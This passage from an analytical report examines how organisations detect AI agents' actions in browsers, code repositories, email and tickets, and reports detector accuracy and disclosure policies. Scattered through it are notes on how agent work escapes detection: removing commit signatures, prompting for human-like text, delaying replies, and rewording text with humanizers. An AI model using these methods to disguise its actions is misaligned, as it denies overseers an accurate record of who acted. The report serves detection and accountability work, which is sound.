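*FP-Agent* found no sign that current agents try to avoid detection by default. Its researchers expect future agents to act more like people, which would shrink the measured differences between the two. Kang and colleagues expect their classifier to become less accurate over time, but they didn't test it on agent versions released after it was trained.

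### Commercial detectors

*FP-Agent* also tested Cloudflare's free bot controls. Each of the seven agents attempted the three tasks with two settings for blocking AI bots turned on. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, and the other six finished. Manus is listed in Cloudflare's directory of bots that identify themselves, so Cloudflare probably recognized it because it identified itself.

The comparison favors *FP-Agent*, which had trained on the same seven agents on the same website. The two Cloudflare settings mainly target crawlers and assistants that fetch pages, and the researchers did not test Cloudflare's paid detection. Still, the result shows that website owners should not expect a free "block AI bots" setting to stop an agent in someone's browser. Web Bot Auth would not have helped with Atlas, Browser Use, Comet or Skyvern, which do not use it.

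Cloudflare has since added Precursor, a detector based on behavior, which it announced on July 13 in *Precursor introduces session-based bot detection* (2026). Elmore and Wolters explain in *Introducing Precursor* that the tool adds a script to a customer's pages that records pointer movement and typing rhythm, but not which keys the visitor presses. It also checks whether signals agree, such as whether keystrokes occur only while a text field is active. Elmore and Wolters do not report how often Precursor is right.

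In early data from Precursor, sessions often shifted from a person to an agent and back, as when a shopper browses a store and leaves the checkout to an assistant. Lee and Elmore describe this pattern in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, which reports 206 million evaluations across 73,438 domains in 24 hours. The academic tests avoided this difficulty, and every session in *FP-Agent* had a single correct label. If an employee reads invoices for ten minutes and an agent then approves one, the session has two correct labels, and a detector that scores the session as a whole might label it human.

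Another vendor, Arkose Labs, reported for the third quarter of 2026 that 97.7% of the agent sessions it judged legitimate carried no verified disclosure of what the agent was or whom it represented (cited in Stojan, 2026, *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*). In advertising the report, Arkose Labs itself states that fewer than 3% of such sessions carried a verified signature.

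The figure depends on the company's own classification. Arkose Labs sells a product that sorts agents by their behavior, and one of its categories is "non-disclosing good agents". Any people the product mistakes for agents are counted as undisclosed agents, and any agents it mistakes for people are left out. The company also relied on its own judgment in classifying 77.4% of all agent sessions as legitimate. The finding that few agents identify themselves is consistent with the slow adoption of cryptographic signatures, but the exact percentage covers only traffic to Arkose's customers, as Arkose classified it.

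### What to test before using a detector on finance or ticketing screens

None of these results shows how often a detector would correctly tell whether a person or an agent approved an invoice. A company could find out by running a trial on its own system, preferably on a test copy with no real payments. The same employees would approve some invoices by hand and have agents approve others, using the same laptops and browsers for both so that the detector couldn't succeed merely by recognizing the computer. The company would first have to check that it can collect the data. It may not be able to add a script to finance software it rents from a vendor, but a browser extension on company laptops might record the same events.

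How the company divides the data matters as much as the amount. To learn how the detector treats new employees, the company has to keep all sessions from some employees out of the training data and test on those. It should also hold out every session from at least one agent, and test on agent versions released after training. The trial should include employees who use screen readers, dictation, password managers, touchscreens and remote desktops. The company should report false flags separately for each group, because an overall rate of 1% could hide a rate of 50% among the few people who work without a mouse.

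The detector should score each approval as well as each session, using only what it could have observed by then. In *FP-Agent*, the F1 score leveled off after about three minutes with behavior alone and one minute with browser features added. An employee may approve an invoice within ten seconds of opening it, which leaves the detector little more than one pointer movement and one click to examine.

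Tickets provide more evidence because people write in them, but support staff often paste saved replies. A threshold that works on the finance screen could therefore flag many of them as agents, so each screen's threshold needs its own trial.

The company should report recall and the share of human approvals that the detector wrongly flags, because an average F1 score across several agents doesn't show either. By the 3 ÷ n rule, the company would need about 3,000 independent human approvals with no false flags to show that the detector wrongly flags fewer than one in 1,000 human approvals. Several approvals by one person are not fully independent, so the trial would need many employees as well as many invoices. The company would have to repeat at least part of the trial whenever the finance screen or a widely used agent changed.

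## Detecting agent-written changes in code repositories

A website can record how a visitor types and moves the pointer, but a code repository receives only the finished change. An investigator must therefore use the change itself and the text submitted with it to determine whether an employee or an agent wrote it. Many coding agents sign their work, which usually answers the question. Detectors for unsigned work are much less reliable. In a test on 2.7 million changes, about two-thirds of those flagged by the best detector had no known link to an agent.

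### Commits, pull requests and signatures

Git, the program most software teams use to store their code, saves each set of changes as a commit. A commit contains the changed files, a message describing the change, the time, and the author's name and email address. Git takes the name and address from settings on the developer's computer without checking them, so a coding agent on an employee's laptop normally commits under the employee's name.

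On GitHub, the main site for sharing code, developers usually propose changes through a pull request, which bundles one or more commits with a title and a description. Colleagues review the request and, if they accept it, merge it into the default branch, the main version of the project's code. Many teams "squash" a pull request as they merge it, which replaces its commits with a single one. If an agent wrote three of the commits and an employee wrote two, the default branch may show one commit under one name.

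A signature is an explicit mark that an agent leaves on its work. Coding agents leave three common kinds.

| Signature | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bot account | devin-ai-integration[bot] | Absent when the agent uses a developer's account |
| Branch name | A name beginning with "codex/" | Anyone can choose the name |
| Co-author line | Co-Authored-By: Claude | Anyone who can edit the message can remove or add it |

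The co-author line is older than coding agents. GitHub's *Creating a commit with multiple authors or on behalf of an organization* describes it as a line at the end of a commit message that credits another contributor by name and email address. It is plain text that a person or program can write, and nothing verifies it.

### Settings that remove or add a signature

Whether an agent signs a commit depends largely on its settings. By default, Claude Code adds a co-author line naming the model, such as Claude Opus 5.5, to every commit it helps make. A guide by VelvetShark, updated in November 2026, explains how to turn this off with one setting. It gives mundane reasons for doing so, such as wanting sole credit for a personal project or having to meet contribution requirements at work.

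OpenAI's Codex lets users choose the text of the attribution line or leave it blank. *Codex CLI Commit Attribution* (Vaughan, 2026) shows how a team can store this setting in the repository so that it applies to everyone's copy of Codex. The setting can also vary by working mode. In one example, Codex adds the line to its commits when it runs in an automated pipeline but not when a developer uses it to explore ideas.

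Cursor has several separate settings for commit attribution. In *Commit attribution opt-out ignored*, a support thread from mid-2026, Cursor's staff say the editor's setting affects only agents on the user's own computer. Cursor's cloud agents always commit under Cursor's identity and list the user as co-author. Another thread, *Attribution settings not working*, adds that the command-line version has its own setting. It also describes a bug that keeps the signature on when Cursor runs inside certain other editors, even if the user has turned it off.

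A vendor can change the default for crediting its AI tool for all users at once. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code, changed its default for crediting Copilot in three consecutive releases. One of these changes annoyed many developers, as heise online's *WTF* reported. The editor began adding Copilot as a co-author even when a developer had only accepted an inline completion (a suggestion for the next few words or lines). Some developers deleted the credit by hand, but it reappeared in the commit message after they published.

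A developer who accepts a code completion is not using an agent, because the developer still decides on each step. A Copilot credit from the period when Copilot only offered completions is therefore weak evidence that an agent made the change. A sudden rise in signed commits may also reflect a new default setting rather than more use of agents.

### How researchers counted 2.8 million agent pull requests

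Anyone counting agents' work on GitHub has to decide which signatures to trust. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) started with a broad search of public activity from January 2024 to mid-April 2026. They accepted branch names as evidence and found 4,563,819 candidate pull requests.

The researchers then applied stricter rules with two tiers of evidence. The first tier is text that an agent's software writes into the pull request, such as Claude Code's co-author line or a link to the Codex website. The second is an account that only the vendor controls, such as Devin's bot account. They required the text for some agents and accepted either the text or the account for others. They never accepted a branch name alone, because users can choose any name.

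These rules excluded 1,733,535 candidates (38%), nearly all of which had matched only by branch name. The researchers attribute the remaining 2,830,284 pull requests to agents.

The true number is probably much higher. Some of the excluded pull requests must have come from agents, since Codex and Cursor do use those branch names. The search also missed pull requests with no signature and agents whose signatures the researchers had not cataloged, and it did not cover private repositories, where companies keep most of their code. It could overcount when one agent quotes another's signature, but this seems rare, since only 98 of about 4.1 million code review entries matched more than one agent.

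Counting signed agent pull requests gives a lower bound on the total number, but percentages calculated from them may overstate or understate the rate for all agent pull requests. For example, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found that an AI tool, either the one that wrote the pull request or another, had reviewed 8.8% of the agent pull requests they identified. That share could be higher or lower among unsigned ones.

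### Telling five agents apart

To find unsigned work, researchers have looked for distinctive patterns in how agents write and describe code. In *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (January 2026), Ghaleb tested whether a classifier could tell which of five agents had submitted a pull request. The data were 33,580 pull requests by Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code, taken from the public AIDev collection. The classifier used 41 measurements of each pull request, including the length of commit messages, the number of files changed and the density of comments in the code.

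The classifier achieved an F1 score of 97.2%. This is an average weighted by the number of pull requests from each agent, and Codex had submitted 65% of them. The classifier did much worse on Claude Code, which had submitted only 458 pull requests. It correctly identified 57% of those and attributed most of the others to Devin.

The study included no pull requests by people. The classifier could only choose among the five agents, so it would have attributed a person's work to one of them. The 97.2% figure therefore doesn't measure how well the method would detect an undisclosed agent.

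Signatures also affected some of the measurements. The most important one was the share of commits with messages longer than one line, and adding a co-author line to a one-line message is enough to make it count. In Ghaleb's later work, 84% of Devin's commit messages had several lines with signatures included, but only 28% did after Ghaleb removed them. For Copilot, the share fell from 55% to 2%.

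### AgenTag and the comparison with people

In August, *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) added 6,618 pull requests that AIDev labels as human. The new system first deletes signatures, starting with co-author lines and similar credits, then links and templates that identify a tool, and finally any remaining mention of a tool's name. It then converts the remaining text and measurements of the change into a list of numbers that works like a position on a map. Training moves pull requests by the same author closer together, and the system assigns each new pull request to the nearest group.

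On a set with equal numbers of changes from agents and people, AgenTag distinguished the two with an F1 score of 0.89. It scored 0.85 using only the title and description and 0.65 using only the code, so the way agents described their work was much more distinctive than the code they wrote.

Part of the 0.89 might have come from recognizing the project instead of the author, because the human pull requests came from more popular projects. When Ghaleb matched the projects by popularity, the score fell to 0.86. Ghaleb also ran a stricter test, which included only projects with both human and agent pull requests and tested AgenTag on projects missing from its training data. Using titles and descriptions alone, AgenTag scored 0.81. This score is the best guide to how it would perform in a repository it had never seen, if half the pull requests there came from agents.

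Some of the "human" labels were wrong. Ghaleb found explicit signs of AI authorship, such as a tool's co-author line, in 334 of the 6,618 "human" pull requests, or 5%. AgenTag had no access to these signs, yet they appeared in 39% of the 87 "human" pull requests that it rated more than 90% likely to be an agent's. Some of its apparent mistakes were therefore correct, and others may have been too. Ghaleb read the 40 highest-scoring cases and found that 14 disclosed the use of AI, 16 had only the format typical of agents, and 10 were inconclusive.

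AgenTag also achieved an AUC of 0.84 at recognizing agents missing from its training data. Ghaleb trained the system on four agents and measured how well it could tell a fifth agent's pull requests from theirs. The test included no human work, so it does not show how well AgenTag can tell a new agent from a person.

### Single commits at a realistic base rate

In October, Horikawa and colleagues tried the harder task of classifying individual commits in a sample where agents had written only a small share. They collected 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 established public projects over three periods: before AI assistants, after assistants arrived, and from June 2025 to August 2026, when coding agents were available. They used the earlier periods to see how human commits had changed. The main test used 2,704,768 commits from the last period.

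The researchers used signatures to label commits by Claude Code, Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Google Jules. Claude Code made more than four-fifths of these commits. They left out Codex because their rules could not identify its commits. They then deleted the signatures and tested each detector on projects that were not in its training data.

The best detector weighted the words in the commit message and the changed code, giving more weight to words that are rare elsewhere. Its ROC AUC was 0.859. At the threshold the researchers had chosen in advance, its precision was 0.332 and its recall 0.497, with a base rate of 5.9%. For every 10,000 commits, that gives these counts:

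| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent commits | 293 | 297 | 590 |
| Human commits | 590 | 8,820 | 9,410 |
| Total | 883 | 9,117 | 10,000 |

The detector flags 883 commits, of which agents wrote 293 and humans wrote 590. It misses another 297 agent commits. (The number of false flags happens to equal the total number of agent commits.) It wrongly flags only about 6% of human commits, but these false flags outnumber the correct ones because there are 16 times as many human commits as agent commits. Its accuracy is 91%, compared with 94% for a detector that never flags anything.

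Some of the 590 false flags may be correct, because "human" means only that the researchers found no known signature and had no reason to think the account was a bot's. The test could also be too easy, because its agent commits came from people who had left the signature on. Someone who wants to hide an agent may edit the message as well as delete the signature. Horikawa and colleagues conclude that they can't tell which way these problems bias the results.

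The scores are still useful for deciding which commits to check first. Of the 1% of commits that another detector in the study scored highest, 31.6% were by agents. A reviewer who checked the top 100 of 10,000 commits would find about 32 agent commits, versus about six in a random 100, but would leave more than 500 other agent commits unchecked.

The researchers also tested a general-purpose language model, OpenAI's gpt-6-sol, on a smaller, balanced sample. They gave it 16 labeled examples and asked it to score each commit. Its AUC was 0.802, close to that of the two main trained detectors on the same commits. At the real share of agent commits, its precision would be about 14%.

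### Why the results differ so much

| Study | What it classified | Question | Share from agents | Result |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Ghaleb, January | Pull requests | Which of five agents? | 100% | F1 0.97 |
| Ghaleb, August (AgenTag) | Pull requests | Agent or person? | 50% | F1 0.89 |
| Horikawa and colleagues, October | Commits | Agent or person? | 5.9% | Precision 0.33, recall 0.50 |

A pull request offers more evidence than a commit because it has a title, a description and often several commit messages, whereas a person's commit message may be only a few words long. When AgenTag used only the commit messages from each pull request, its F1 score on balanced data was 0.769. The best detector in Horikawa and colleagues' balanced sample scored 0.780 on single commits. The two studies' results are therefore close when the evidence and the share of agent-written changes are similar.

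The base rate explains most of the remaining gap. Suppose a detector catches 89% of agent pull requests and wrongly flags 11% of human ones. On a test set with equal numbers of each, its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.89. If agents wrote only 590 of 10,000 pull requests, the same detector would flag 525 of them and 1,035 human ones, for a precision of about 34%. AgenTag's error rates may not be exactly these, but a detector that scores 0.89 on balanced data can still be wrong in about two out of three flags in a real repository.

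Averaging F1 scores across agents and people can also hide poor precision. In the table of 10,000 commits, the F1 score for agent commits is about 0.40. The average of the agent and human F1 scores, weighted by the number of commits in each group, is 0.919, because people wrote 94% of the commits and the detector classifies most of those correctly.

Detectors perform even worse on agents that were not in their training data. Horikawa and colleagues removed Claude Code from the training data, along with every project that used it, and tested the detectors on its commits. The word-based detector's AUC fell to 0.524, barely better than guessing. A second detector, based on measurements such as message length, reached 0.702. But the threshold that suited the known agents was much too high for Claude Code, so the second detector caught only 0.5% of its commits. A company that trained a detector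 on last year's agents could miss nearly all of a new agent's commits.

### Message length and the size of the change

The detectors mostly pick up verbosity. In the typical project, the median Claude Code commit message had 73 words, compared with 10 for human messages in the same period. Agents also tended to change more lines. Horikawa and colleagues built a detector that used only the number of words in the message, lines changed and files changed. Its AUC was 0.789, almost the same as the 0.792 of their detector with 32 measurements.

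The changed code added little to detection beyond what the message provided. The word-based detector's AUC fell from 0.859 to 0.716 when it was given only the changed code, but did not fall when it was given only the message.

The researchers then checked how much of the signal remained after controlling for size. They compared agent commits with human commits from the same project, programming language and month that had messages of similar length and changes of similar size.

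| Agent | AUC, all commits | AUC, commits of similar size |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Code | 0.786 | 0.543 |
| Copilot | 0.824 | 0.692 |

For Claude Code, almost nothing remained. An employee who writes thorough messages for large changes would therefore look much like Claude Code to this detector, and Claude Code would look human if it wrote short messages for small changes. Its style is easy to change. Ghaleb points out that a developer can ask for plain, human-like text in a project file that the agent reads before it starts.

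Copilot kept more of its signal, but leftover signatures can inflate such results. Copilot often begins a pull request with a commit called "Initial plan", and that phrase can remain in the message when a team squashes the commits. Leaving this phrase and the co-author lines in the text raised the word-based detector's AUC for Copilot from 0.737 to 0.907 on commits of similar size.

### Changes over time

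Horikawa and colleagues also trained a detector on commits from June 2025 and tested it on each of the next 14 months. Its AUC for Copilot fell from 0.83 in July 2025 to 0.61 in May 2026, then recovered to 0.78 in August without retraining. The share of Copilot messages containing "Initial plan" also fell, from 26.3% in February to 8.8% in April, and then recovered, so a temporary change in Copilot's templates may explain the dip in AUC.

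For Claude Code, the AUC stayed between 0.67 and 0.78, but at the original threshold the detector caught no more than 9.1% of the agent's commits in any later month. Precision rose from 2.8% to 32% because Claude Code's share of the commits grew from 0.3% to 10.8%. A company that tracked only precision would have wrongly concluded that the detector had improved.

Human commits are changing too. The median message grew from seven words in 2020–21 to nine in 2025–26, and the median change grew from 16 lines to 21. This growth, some of which may come from undisclosed use of AI tools, narrows the difference between human and agent commits that detectors rely on.

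Retraining helps in some cases. The word-based detector had an AUC of 0.801 for Claude Code in August when trained on data up to July 2026, compared with 0.631 when trained only on data from June 2025. But the new training examples came from signed commits, so retraining a detector for unsigned work depends on other people continuing to sign their commits.

### The disputed open-tv pull request

Horikawa and colleagues describe a case that none of this evidence can settle. A contributor to open-tv, an open-source media player, submitted a pull request that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines, with no agent signature in its commits. The maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, closed it as likely AI-generated. The contributor said AI tools had provided only autocompletion. More than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment.

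An agent could have written a change this large, but so could a person who worked for weeks before sharing anything. A detector would probably give the pull request a high score because of its size, but the maintainer had already noticed the size, so the score would add little. Many people endorsed the maintainer's view, but they may not have had any further evidence.

The contributor's account is equally hard to check. Someone who accepts one autocomplete suggestion after another can produce a lot of code, and it may read like an agent's work. The contributor could then be telling the truth about the tool even if the maintainer was right that a model wrote most of the code.

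Records made during the work, such as an agent's session history or a series of small commits, might have resolved the dispute. An open-source project can only ask for these, and a contributor's lack of records is not an admission. An employer in the same position could examine the company laptop and its logs.

The maintainer did not have to determine whether an agent wrote the change before rejecting it. A project can refuse 8,770 lines because nobody has time to review them, or because the contributor can't explain how they work. Recording that the contributor lied about using an agent would require much better evidence.

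### Disclosure rules in open-source projects

Open-source projects receive code from strangers whose computers they cannot inspect, so many now have rules on disclosing AI use. The rules vary widely, according to a Talk Python episode that discussed the policies of 86 open-source foundations.

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has one of the most closely watched rules. It grew out of a meeting of kernel maintainers in late 2025 and took effect with Linux 7.0, as It's FOSS reported in *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* allows AI help as long as contributors follow the normal development process and licensing requirements. Contributors should also add a line to the commit message. *Guidance for AI tools and developers using AI assistance*, a copy of the rule's text, gives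 this example:

```text
Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus coccinelle sparse
```

The line identifies the AI tool, its model version and any specialized analysis programs the contributor used. An agent may not add the kernel's "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies the contributor's right to submit the code. A person has to add it and take full responsibility for the change, so kernel maintainers can hold someone accountable for a faulty commit even if nobody discloses the agent that wrote it.

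Enforcement of the disclosure rule is weak. According to It's FOSS, the developer who drafted the rule promised to put it in writing but did not commit to enforcing it. *docs: add an Assisted-by mention*, a 2026 patch to the kernel's guide for contributors, mildly warns that failure to disclose "may impede the acceptance of your work".

Maintainers disagree about the line's value. In *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, Brauner (2026) proposed in July that contributors should no longer have to identify the specific model, arguing that naming it gave software companies free advertising and added little useful information. One reply said that at least one maintainer was already deleting the lines before accepting patches. Counting AI-assisted kernel commits from these lines will therefore miss some that contributors disclosed.

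In the mailing-list discussion of Brauner's proposal, one developer argued that the project can't enforce disclosure because contributors can deny using AI and "there is no definite proof". On this view, the rule penalizes honest contributors, who attract extra scrutiny that others avoid. Another participant replied that concealment also has consequences, because kernel development depends on trust and maintainers will demand more from someone who has deceived them.

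Concealing AI use can have serious consequences if others discover it. Tom's Hardware's *Linux lays down the law on AI-generated code* describes a dispute at GZDoom, a project that maintains software for running the game *Doom*. After a developer used AI-generated patches without disclosing them and dismissed the complaints, most of the contributors left and started a rival version. But developers face such consequences only if the project's other members find out and care about disclosure.

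Other projects prohibit some or all AI output. In May 2025, Willison (2025) quoted a rule from Servo, a browser engine, that banned AI-generated code, documentation and comments. Jellyfin, a media server, bans AI output from direct communication, including issues and pull request descriptions. Contributors who comply write those descriptions themselves, so the text that AgenTag found most informative no longer helps to reveal an agent. A detector could then attribute a pull request to a human even if an agent wrote the code.

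The Open Transit Software Foundation, which makes public-transport software, relies on its reviewers' judgment to identify AI-generated code. In its policy, Brethorst (2025) warns that maintainers may close a pull request without explanation if it seems AI-generated to them. Contributors may use AI tools, but they must understand all of the code and be able to answer questions about it. Brethorst also advises them to tidy AI output until it looks like their own work. The policy is a reasonable way to protect reviewers' time, but it makes agents harder to detect. Reviewers' impressions can also be wrong, so the closure of a pull request under this policy is not evidence that an agent wrote it.

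### Recording attribution at commit time

A company controls its developers' tools more than an open-source project does, so it can record who wrote a change when the commit is made. Horikawa and colleagues recommend this over trying to detect agent-written changes later. They suggest requiring a disclosure line and checking for it in continuous integration, the automatic tests that run on each proposed change.

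The company could require every commit message for the billing software to state which agent wrote the change or that no agent did. The automatic check would reject a message with neither statement. This would catch forgotten settings and changed defaults, which can otherwise make an agent's commits look like human work. The check could not verify that a statement was true, but an employee who wanted to hide an agent would have to write a false statement instead of just leaving a line out.

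Giving the agent its own account provides stronger evidence. Cursor's cloud agents already work this way, and users can't turn off the agent's identity in the editor's settings. The company could also have each agent cryptographically sign its commits with a key that employees cannot use. The signature would show which agent submitted the change, and the provenance log could link the change to the employee's instruction. An agent running on a laptop under the employee's account could still bypass these measures unless the company blocked commits from such agents.

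The record also has to survive the merge. Squashing commits can drop their co-author lines or combine an agent's work with a person's under one label. Horikawa and colleagues therefore favor cryptographically signed metadata that stays with the change through edits and squashes. Until its tools support that, the company could keep the original commits and copy their disclosure lines into the merged commit.

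Even accurate attribution applies only to a single commit. In one study that Horikawa and colleagues cite, 45.1% of merged Claude Code pull requests had needed further changes, such as bug fixes. If an agent writes a billing change and an employee then corrects the tax rate in it, the company needs the two edits in separate commits, each attributed to its author, to know who set the rate that customers paid.

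## Looking for agents in email, tickets and finance records

Emails and approvals often give a detector less to examine than a commit, which contains the author's work. An email may be only two sentences long, and an approval may be a single click. The most useful evidence in these systems is usually the application that connected to the account. Timing is weaker evidence, and wording is the weakest. Researchers have tested detectors of AI-written text extensively, but signs based on applications and timing have no established error rates. A company that relies on these signs should first test them on messages and approvals whose origin it already knows.

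### The application that sent an email

Microsoft's mail service, Exchange Online, keeps audit records of activity in each mailbox. A record can show the account that acted, the mailbox's owner, the network address, a session number and the type of program that connected. Microsoft documents several program types, and each narrows the possible senders differently.

| Value in the record | Type of access | Possible senders |
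|---|---|---|
| Client=OWA | Outlook in a web browser | The employee or a browser agent |
| Client=ActiveSync | Mail on a mobile device | Usually the employee |
| Client=IMAP4 | A general mail protocol | A mail program, a script or an agent |
| Client=WebServices | Access by a program | A mail program, a script or an agent |

In May 2025, Exchange Online audit logs gained a more precise field, ActorInfoString. It records the "true user agent" behind each action, according to Microsoft's *Introducing ActorInfoString in Exchange Online audit logs* (2025). "User agent" is an old term for any program that connects on a user's behalf, so the field also appears for ordinary mail programs. In Microsoft's example, the program supplied no name but had an application ID, which an administrator can look up in the company's directory.

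Agents with their own identity in Microsoft's directory are easier to find, because administrators can filter sign-ins with an "is Agent" setting. Microsoft warns that these agents' sign-ins may appear in any of four logs, because some agents sign in with a user's delegated permissions and others with their own. An investigator who searches only the log of user sign-ins could miss them.

Delegated mailbox access makes agents harder to find in email. Exchange lets one account "send as" another, so the recipient sees only the mailbox owner's name. Executives' assistants have long used this feature, and an agent with its own account can use it too. The audit record should still contain the agent's account in one field and the mailbox owner's address in another.

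Email audit logs are sometimes wrong. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Reveals Audit Gap for Delegate Send Actions* (2022) found that Exchange had logged some owners' own messages as delegated ones, mostly when they wrote to outside recipients from Outlook's mobile app. Real delegated messages from the same app were missing from the main audit log. Microsoft also disclosed that Exchange had failed to create some entries for delegated messages during eight weeks in early 2022, and nobody could recover them. These faults are old, but a company can check for similar ones by sending a test message through each route and checking the log.

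### Reply times, bursts and working hours

The delay before a reply can show that nobody typed it. Suppose an employee's account answers a supplier's question with 250 words after 40 seconds. Typing that reply would require 375 words a minute, several times the speed of a fast typist. But the employee may have pasted a saved reply or sent a draft that Copilot had prepared, so the speed does not rule out a human sender.

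A burst of messages can come from an agent, a mail merge or a person. A mail merge, which inserts names into one template, sends nearly identical messages at steady intervals. An agent working through an inbox would more likely send different texts at uneven intervals, because some messages take more steps to answer than others. A person who writes ten replies on a plane may send them all at once when the laptop reconnects.

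Mail sent at 3 a.m. may come from an agent, or from an employee who scheduled it the evening before. Exchange records times in UTC, so an investigator who forgets to convert them could mistake a Sydney employee's morning for late-night activity. Checking for activity at odd hours would also miss an agent that an employee runs only during the workday, such as from 9:10 to 9:20. Anyone who wants an agent's replies to look human can also tell it to wait before sending them.

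For a single suspicious message, a reasonable order of work is:

1. Find the audit record and note the program, application ID, session, account and mailbox owner.
2. Look up the application ID and check whether the employee granted that application permission to send mail.
3. Rule out automatic replies, forwarding rules, scheduled messages and mail that waited for a connection.
4. Compare the delay and the hour with the same employee's earlier mail, ideally from before they had access to an agent.

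The first two steps can identify the agent if it connected through its own application. If the record shows only Outlook in a browser, the last two steps can provide evidence for or against an agent's involvement but can't prove that an agent sent the message.

### AI-text detectors and short messages

Detectors of AI-written text now perform very well on long documents. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, tested specialized detectors and general-purpose language models on more than 36,000 documents. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the fully AI-written texts. Pangram flagged none of the 9,687 English texts written by people, and Gemini flagged one. One of the researchers works for Pangram. The documents averaged 751 words and came from sources such as essays, news, fiction and peer reviews,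 so the results are weak evidence of how well detectors work on a two-sentence email.

Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, tested three free detectors on passages of 10 to 200 tokens. A token is a word or part of one, and 200 tokens is about 150 English words. Each detector averages a score over the tokens in a passage. An average over few tokens varies more, so more human passages exceed a fixed threshold by chance. If human writing has the same average score at every length, the share of human passages that the detector wrongly flags is:

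false positive rate at n tokens = 1 − Φ(z × √(n ÷ n₀))

Here n₀ is the passage length at which someone set the threshold, and z is how many standard deviations the threshold lies above the human average at that length. Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a value. A threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human passages at 200 tokens has a z of about 2.33. At 50 tokens, the square root of 50/200 is one-half, so the same threshold wrongly flags about 12% of human passages.

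The researchers then measured real detectors, aiming for a false positive rate of 5%. The best of the three, Binoculars, gave these results:

| Passage length | Human passages flagged, threshold set at 200 tokens | AI passages caught, threshold set for each length |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10 tokens | 29.4% | 10.5% |
| 50 tokens | 16.7% | 21.6% |
| 100 tokens | 19.1% | 29.3% |
| 200 tokens | 6.8% | 59.1% |

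Setting a separate threshold for each text length kept false positives near 5% on average, but the detector missed most of the AI text. If AI had written 100 of 1,000 emails of about 100 tokens each, the detector would flag roughly 29 of the AI emails and 45 of the 900 human ones, for a precision of 39%. Janga and Zhan recommend that a detector return "not enough text" for lengths at which it would catch too few AI passages. If the minimum recall were 50%, only Binoculars at 200 tokens would classify text.

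Commercial detectors seem to do better on short passages, but a company can't assume that a low error rate on product reviews will apply to its email, because error rates can vary greatly with the type of writing. One detector that Janga and Zhan tested wrongly flagged 13.2% of Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of news passages, using the same threshold for all 50-token passages. They did not test business messages.

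The error rate also depends on which labels and confidence levels a company treats as a detection. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) applied Pangram and another commercial detector, GPTZero, to essays from before ChatGPT's release. Both rarely labeled an essay "AI". Also counting "mixed" labels and accepting lower confidence raised GPTZero's false positive rate about tenfold.

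Detectors can also flag text that AI has only lightly edited. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that, in tests on published abstracts, Pangram flagged 64–80% of lightly edited texts and GPTZero flagged 38–49%. An employee who asks a tool to correct their grammar could trigger a flag. Someone trying to hide AI use could evade detection by rewording the text with a "humanizer". In the tests, more than 96% of the AI-labeled rewrites escaped both detectors after this step.

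Employees writing in a second language are especially likely to use such help, and some detectors flag their writing even when they don't. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 free detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers had written before ChatGPT. False positive rates ranged from 0% for Binoculars to 100% for a detector based on how predictable each word is. Corrections by a professional editor lowered one detector's rate from 16.7% to 7.6% and raised another's from 25.2% to 31.6%. The manuscripts had a median length of 950 words, and the study included neither commercial detectors nor a comparison group of native speakers. Even with Janga and Zhan's results, there is no reliable false positive rate for short business emails by non-native writers.

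Detectors trained on English can fail completely in other languages. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) reports that one public detector flagged 81.4% of human-written Kazakh passages as AI-generated. Its ROC AUC was 0.292, so it usually gave human text a higher AI score than machine text.

Even a perfect detector of AI-written text could not show that an agent sent an email, because an employee may have sent a draft that Copilot wrote. An agent may also send a reply as short as "Approved, thanks", which anyone could have written. A positive result may justify checking which application sent the email, but it should not count as a finding about the sender.

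### Tickets

A support ticket's history records each change to its status, priority, category and owner, but it can omit the agent that made the change. Jira's history, for example, can list only the user who invoked the agent. The search should therefore start with the organization's audit log, which may identify the connecting application. If it doesn't, the order and speed of the changes are some evidence of whether an agent made them.

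| Sign | Person | Fixed script | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting application | Browser or mobile app | Automation rule or an integration's key | AI tool, shared key or the employee's browser |
| Order of field changes | Varies, with corrections | Same fields in the same order | Varies with what the ticket asks |
| Delay before the first change | Usually long enough to read the ticket | Nearly constant | Longer when the task needs more steps |
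| Ticket with unusual wording | Interprets it or asks a question | Ignores it or applies the wrong rule | Usually attempts an answer |

The table is based on how each kind of handler works, not on measurements. The browser and code studies did not examine ticket handling, so their accuracy figures do not apply to it.

Investigators can start by comparing tickets that ask for the same thing in different words. A script that looks for "password reset" will handle a ticket containing that phrase but miss "the portal throws me out whenever I change my login". An agent would probably handle both and write a different comment on each. This comparison can still mislead, because a script that isn't an agent might also handle both if it uses a language model to choose a category and then follows fixed steps.

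Changes made by people can also look automated. Many support tools have macros, which apply several field changes and a saved reply with one click. If a ticket's priority, category and owner all change within the same second, the employee may have used a macro. A manager who closes 40 old tickets in a bulk edit leaves 40 log entries with nearly the same timestamp. Conversely, an agent that waits for approval can be mistaken for a person, because the delay before its change depends on when someone clicks.

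To avoid these errors, an investigator can first exclude changes made by known automation rules, macros and bulk edits, then group the rest by application and account. Within each group, the investigator can compare the order of changes on similar tickets and read the comments. A sudden shift in one employee's pattern is more informative than a difference between two employees, who may handle different kinds of requests.

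A company can test how well reviewers recognize agents from tickets by giving them tickets from declared agents, known scripts and observed staff, with the application names hidden, and asking them to classify each one. Reviewers may do worse on undisclosed agents than on this test, because a browser agent in an employee's session could behave differently from the company's official one.

### Approval limits and the two-person rule

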